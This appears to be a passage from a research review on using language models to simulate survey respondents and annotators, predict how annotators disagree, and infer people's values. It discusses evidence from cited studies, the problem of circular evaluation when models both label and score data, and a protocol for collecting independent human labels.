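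One reason may be that demographic traits are weak predictors of how someone will label a text. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, examined when two models gave the same label as an individual annotator in five datasets on offensive language. Gender and ethnicity explained almost none of this agreement (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). The figure rose to 0.213 when the researchers added the post's rating, how much annotators disagreed about it, how sensitive each annotator was, and how typical they were of their group.

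*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that predicting a group's average is much easier than simulating its members. A model can estimate that 60% of farmers see self-determination in a proposal without identifying which ones do. Persona prompting may therefore be worth trying again for group averages, with a separate check for each group, because a model can match the overall average and still be wrong about every group. For example, if 80% of farmers and 20% of an equal number of townspeople see a value in a proposal, a model that predicts 50% for both groups gets the overall average right but is off by 30 points for each group.

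Information about a person's values seems to help more than demographics. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* had a Llama model advise people on dilemmas, then measured how well the values in the advice matched each person's PVQ profile.

| What the model knew about the person | Rank correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 |
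| Full PVQ profile | 0.292 |
| Only the values most relevant to the dilemma | 0.372 |

Demographics made practically no difference, while selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying the full profile. *ValueSim* (2025) reports a similar result. It simulated 100 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and performed better when the model was given generated backstories than when it was given all 232 of a person's other answers. However, giving advice that suits someone's values is different from predicting how that person would label a text, and another language model scored the advice.

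A model can also predict the spread of annotators' readings directly, without role-playing an annotator. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, told four small models to consider different perspectives on possibly hateful or offensive posts. This helped the models predict the majority label, but they still had trouble reproducing how annotators divided. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared 60 set-ups on three tasks. Reasoning learned from problems with checkable answers made predictions of disagreement worse, perhaps because such training rewards settling on one answer. Asking ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their predictions.

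Newer models match human votes more closely when they give probabilities. Wang and Li asked three models from 2025 and 2026 how likely each label was for news sentences that five people had labelled. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human votes was between 0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 when they kept only each model's top answer. Because each sentence had only five votes, some of the remaining divergence is sampling noise.

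### Participants with preset values

Researchers never know the true ranking of a real person's values, but they can invent a participant with a known ranking, simulate her choices and explanations, and check whether their method recovers that ranking.

Such a test is good for finding faults in a method. In the Dutch energy survey, the method that used only choices could never rank self-determination above nature and landscape. A simulated resident who put self-determination first would have revealed this at once, while researchers might have blamed a real resident's odd ranking on her own inconsistency. Researchers can also vary how many explanations a simulated resident writes, to see how much text the method needs.

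However, recovering the preset values shows only that the method works if people turn values into choices the way the simulation does. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone cannot separate what someone wants from how she decides. For example, someone who always picks the best option for her values behaves exactly like someone with the opposite values who always picks the worst. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this, because some wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one, so the method also needs an assumption about how people decide that comes from neither their behaviour nor a preference for simplicity.

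A resident who gives all her points to the market option may want low costs and expect the market to deliver them, or she may care most about the landscape and believe, perhaps wrongly, that companies would build fewer wind turbines. A simulation that assumes well-informed residents will never produce the second case. Real participants also did things that a simple rule would miss, such as giving an option a few points just to criticise it. Researchers should therefore simulate several decision rules, including some that contradict the estimation method's assumptions, and report how much less accurately the method recovers the simulated residents' values.

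Language models make simulated participants more lifelike, but a model told to value nature most may simply write that nature matters most to it, which makes its ranking far easier to recover than a real person's. *SimAI* (2026) tested whether simulated interviewees with different psychological profiles behaved differently, and found that conversations from the same profile were generally more alike than those from different profiles. This shows that the profile affects what the model writes, but researchers would have to compare the conversations with those of real people who have these profiles to show that the effect is the same in people.

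### When models write, label and score the data

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* took its value profiles from real people but used language models for most other steps. A model wrote 1,501 dilemmas, each with two opposing replies, and three model judgements per reply determined which values the reply expressed. GPT-4o-mini then rated the values in the advice. The same kind of classifier also chose which values the advice should emphasise and which counted in the score. If it missed a value that mattered to someone, the advice would ignore that value and the score would not reflect the omission.

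Using language models to write, label and rate texts is circular because the same misreading can enter at every step. If the models all interpret appeals to community as conformity, the writer will use such appeals to express conformity, the labeller will label them as conformity, and the rater will score them highly. The final score will be high, although human readers might see benevolence instead. Related models are especially likely to share misreadings, but models from different companies can share them too. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the moral principles that people and models cited for the same judgements. In everyday moral cases, the overlap (principles both cited, as a share of those either cited) averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between leading models from three companies. Yet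 those models matched the human majority's verdicts 88% to 89% of the time. Labelling a value is more like citing a principle than giving a verdict, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that people would choose the same label.

Using model-made labels as the reference can also make models look more accurate than people. On the Russian texts, the best model matched the reference labels 85.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for human annotators. Two other models had set those labels, so the result doesn't mean the best model understands values better than people do.

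The study of PVQ profiles included a human check. Fifty-one people rated how strongly pieces of advice expressed certain values, and their 3,060 ratings correlated at 0.48 with GPT-4o-mini's. When the model had been told which values to emphasise, people rated those values 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale, while other values hardly changed, so the effect was real but small. The check did not cover the method with the highest automatic score, which combined prompting with further training and reached a correlation of 0.522. This omission matters because an automatic judge's error can depend on the method, which can distort comparisons between methods. In a separate check on the quality of reasoning, the automatic judge, GPT-4o, scored that method's advice 0.47 points lower than people did, but ordinary advice only 0.13 points lower.

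To break the circle, human labels have to enter at a point that no model controls. The minimum is modest:

1. Draw about 100 texts at random from everything the method will be used on, before any model filters them.
2. Have at least three people from the relevant population label each text without seeing the models' labels, with "none" as a possible answer.
3. Report how often a single human judgement matches the model, next to how often two people match each other.
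4. Score every method under comparison against the human labels as well, and check whether the order stays the same.

At the pace Kaptein estimated for the energy survey, 300 labels would take about six hours. Comparing methods with similar scores requires a larger sample, as does evaluating rare values, since 100 random texts may contain only one or two examples of a rare value. If the labels are meant to represent the authors' own values, the people in the second step have to be the authors.
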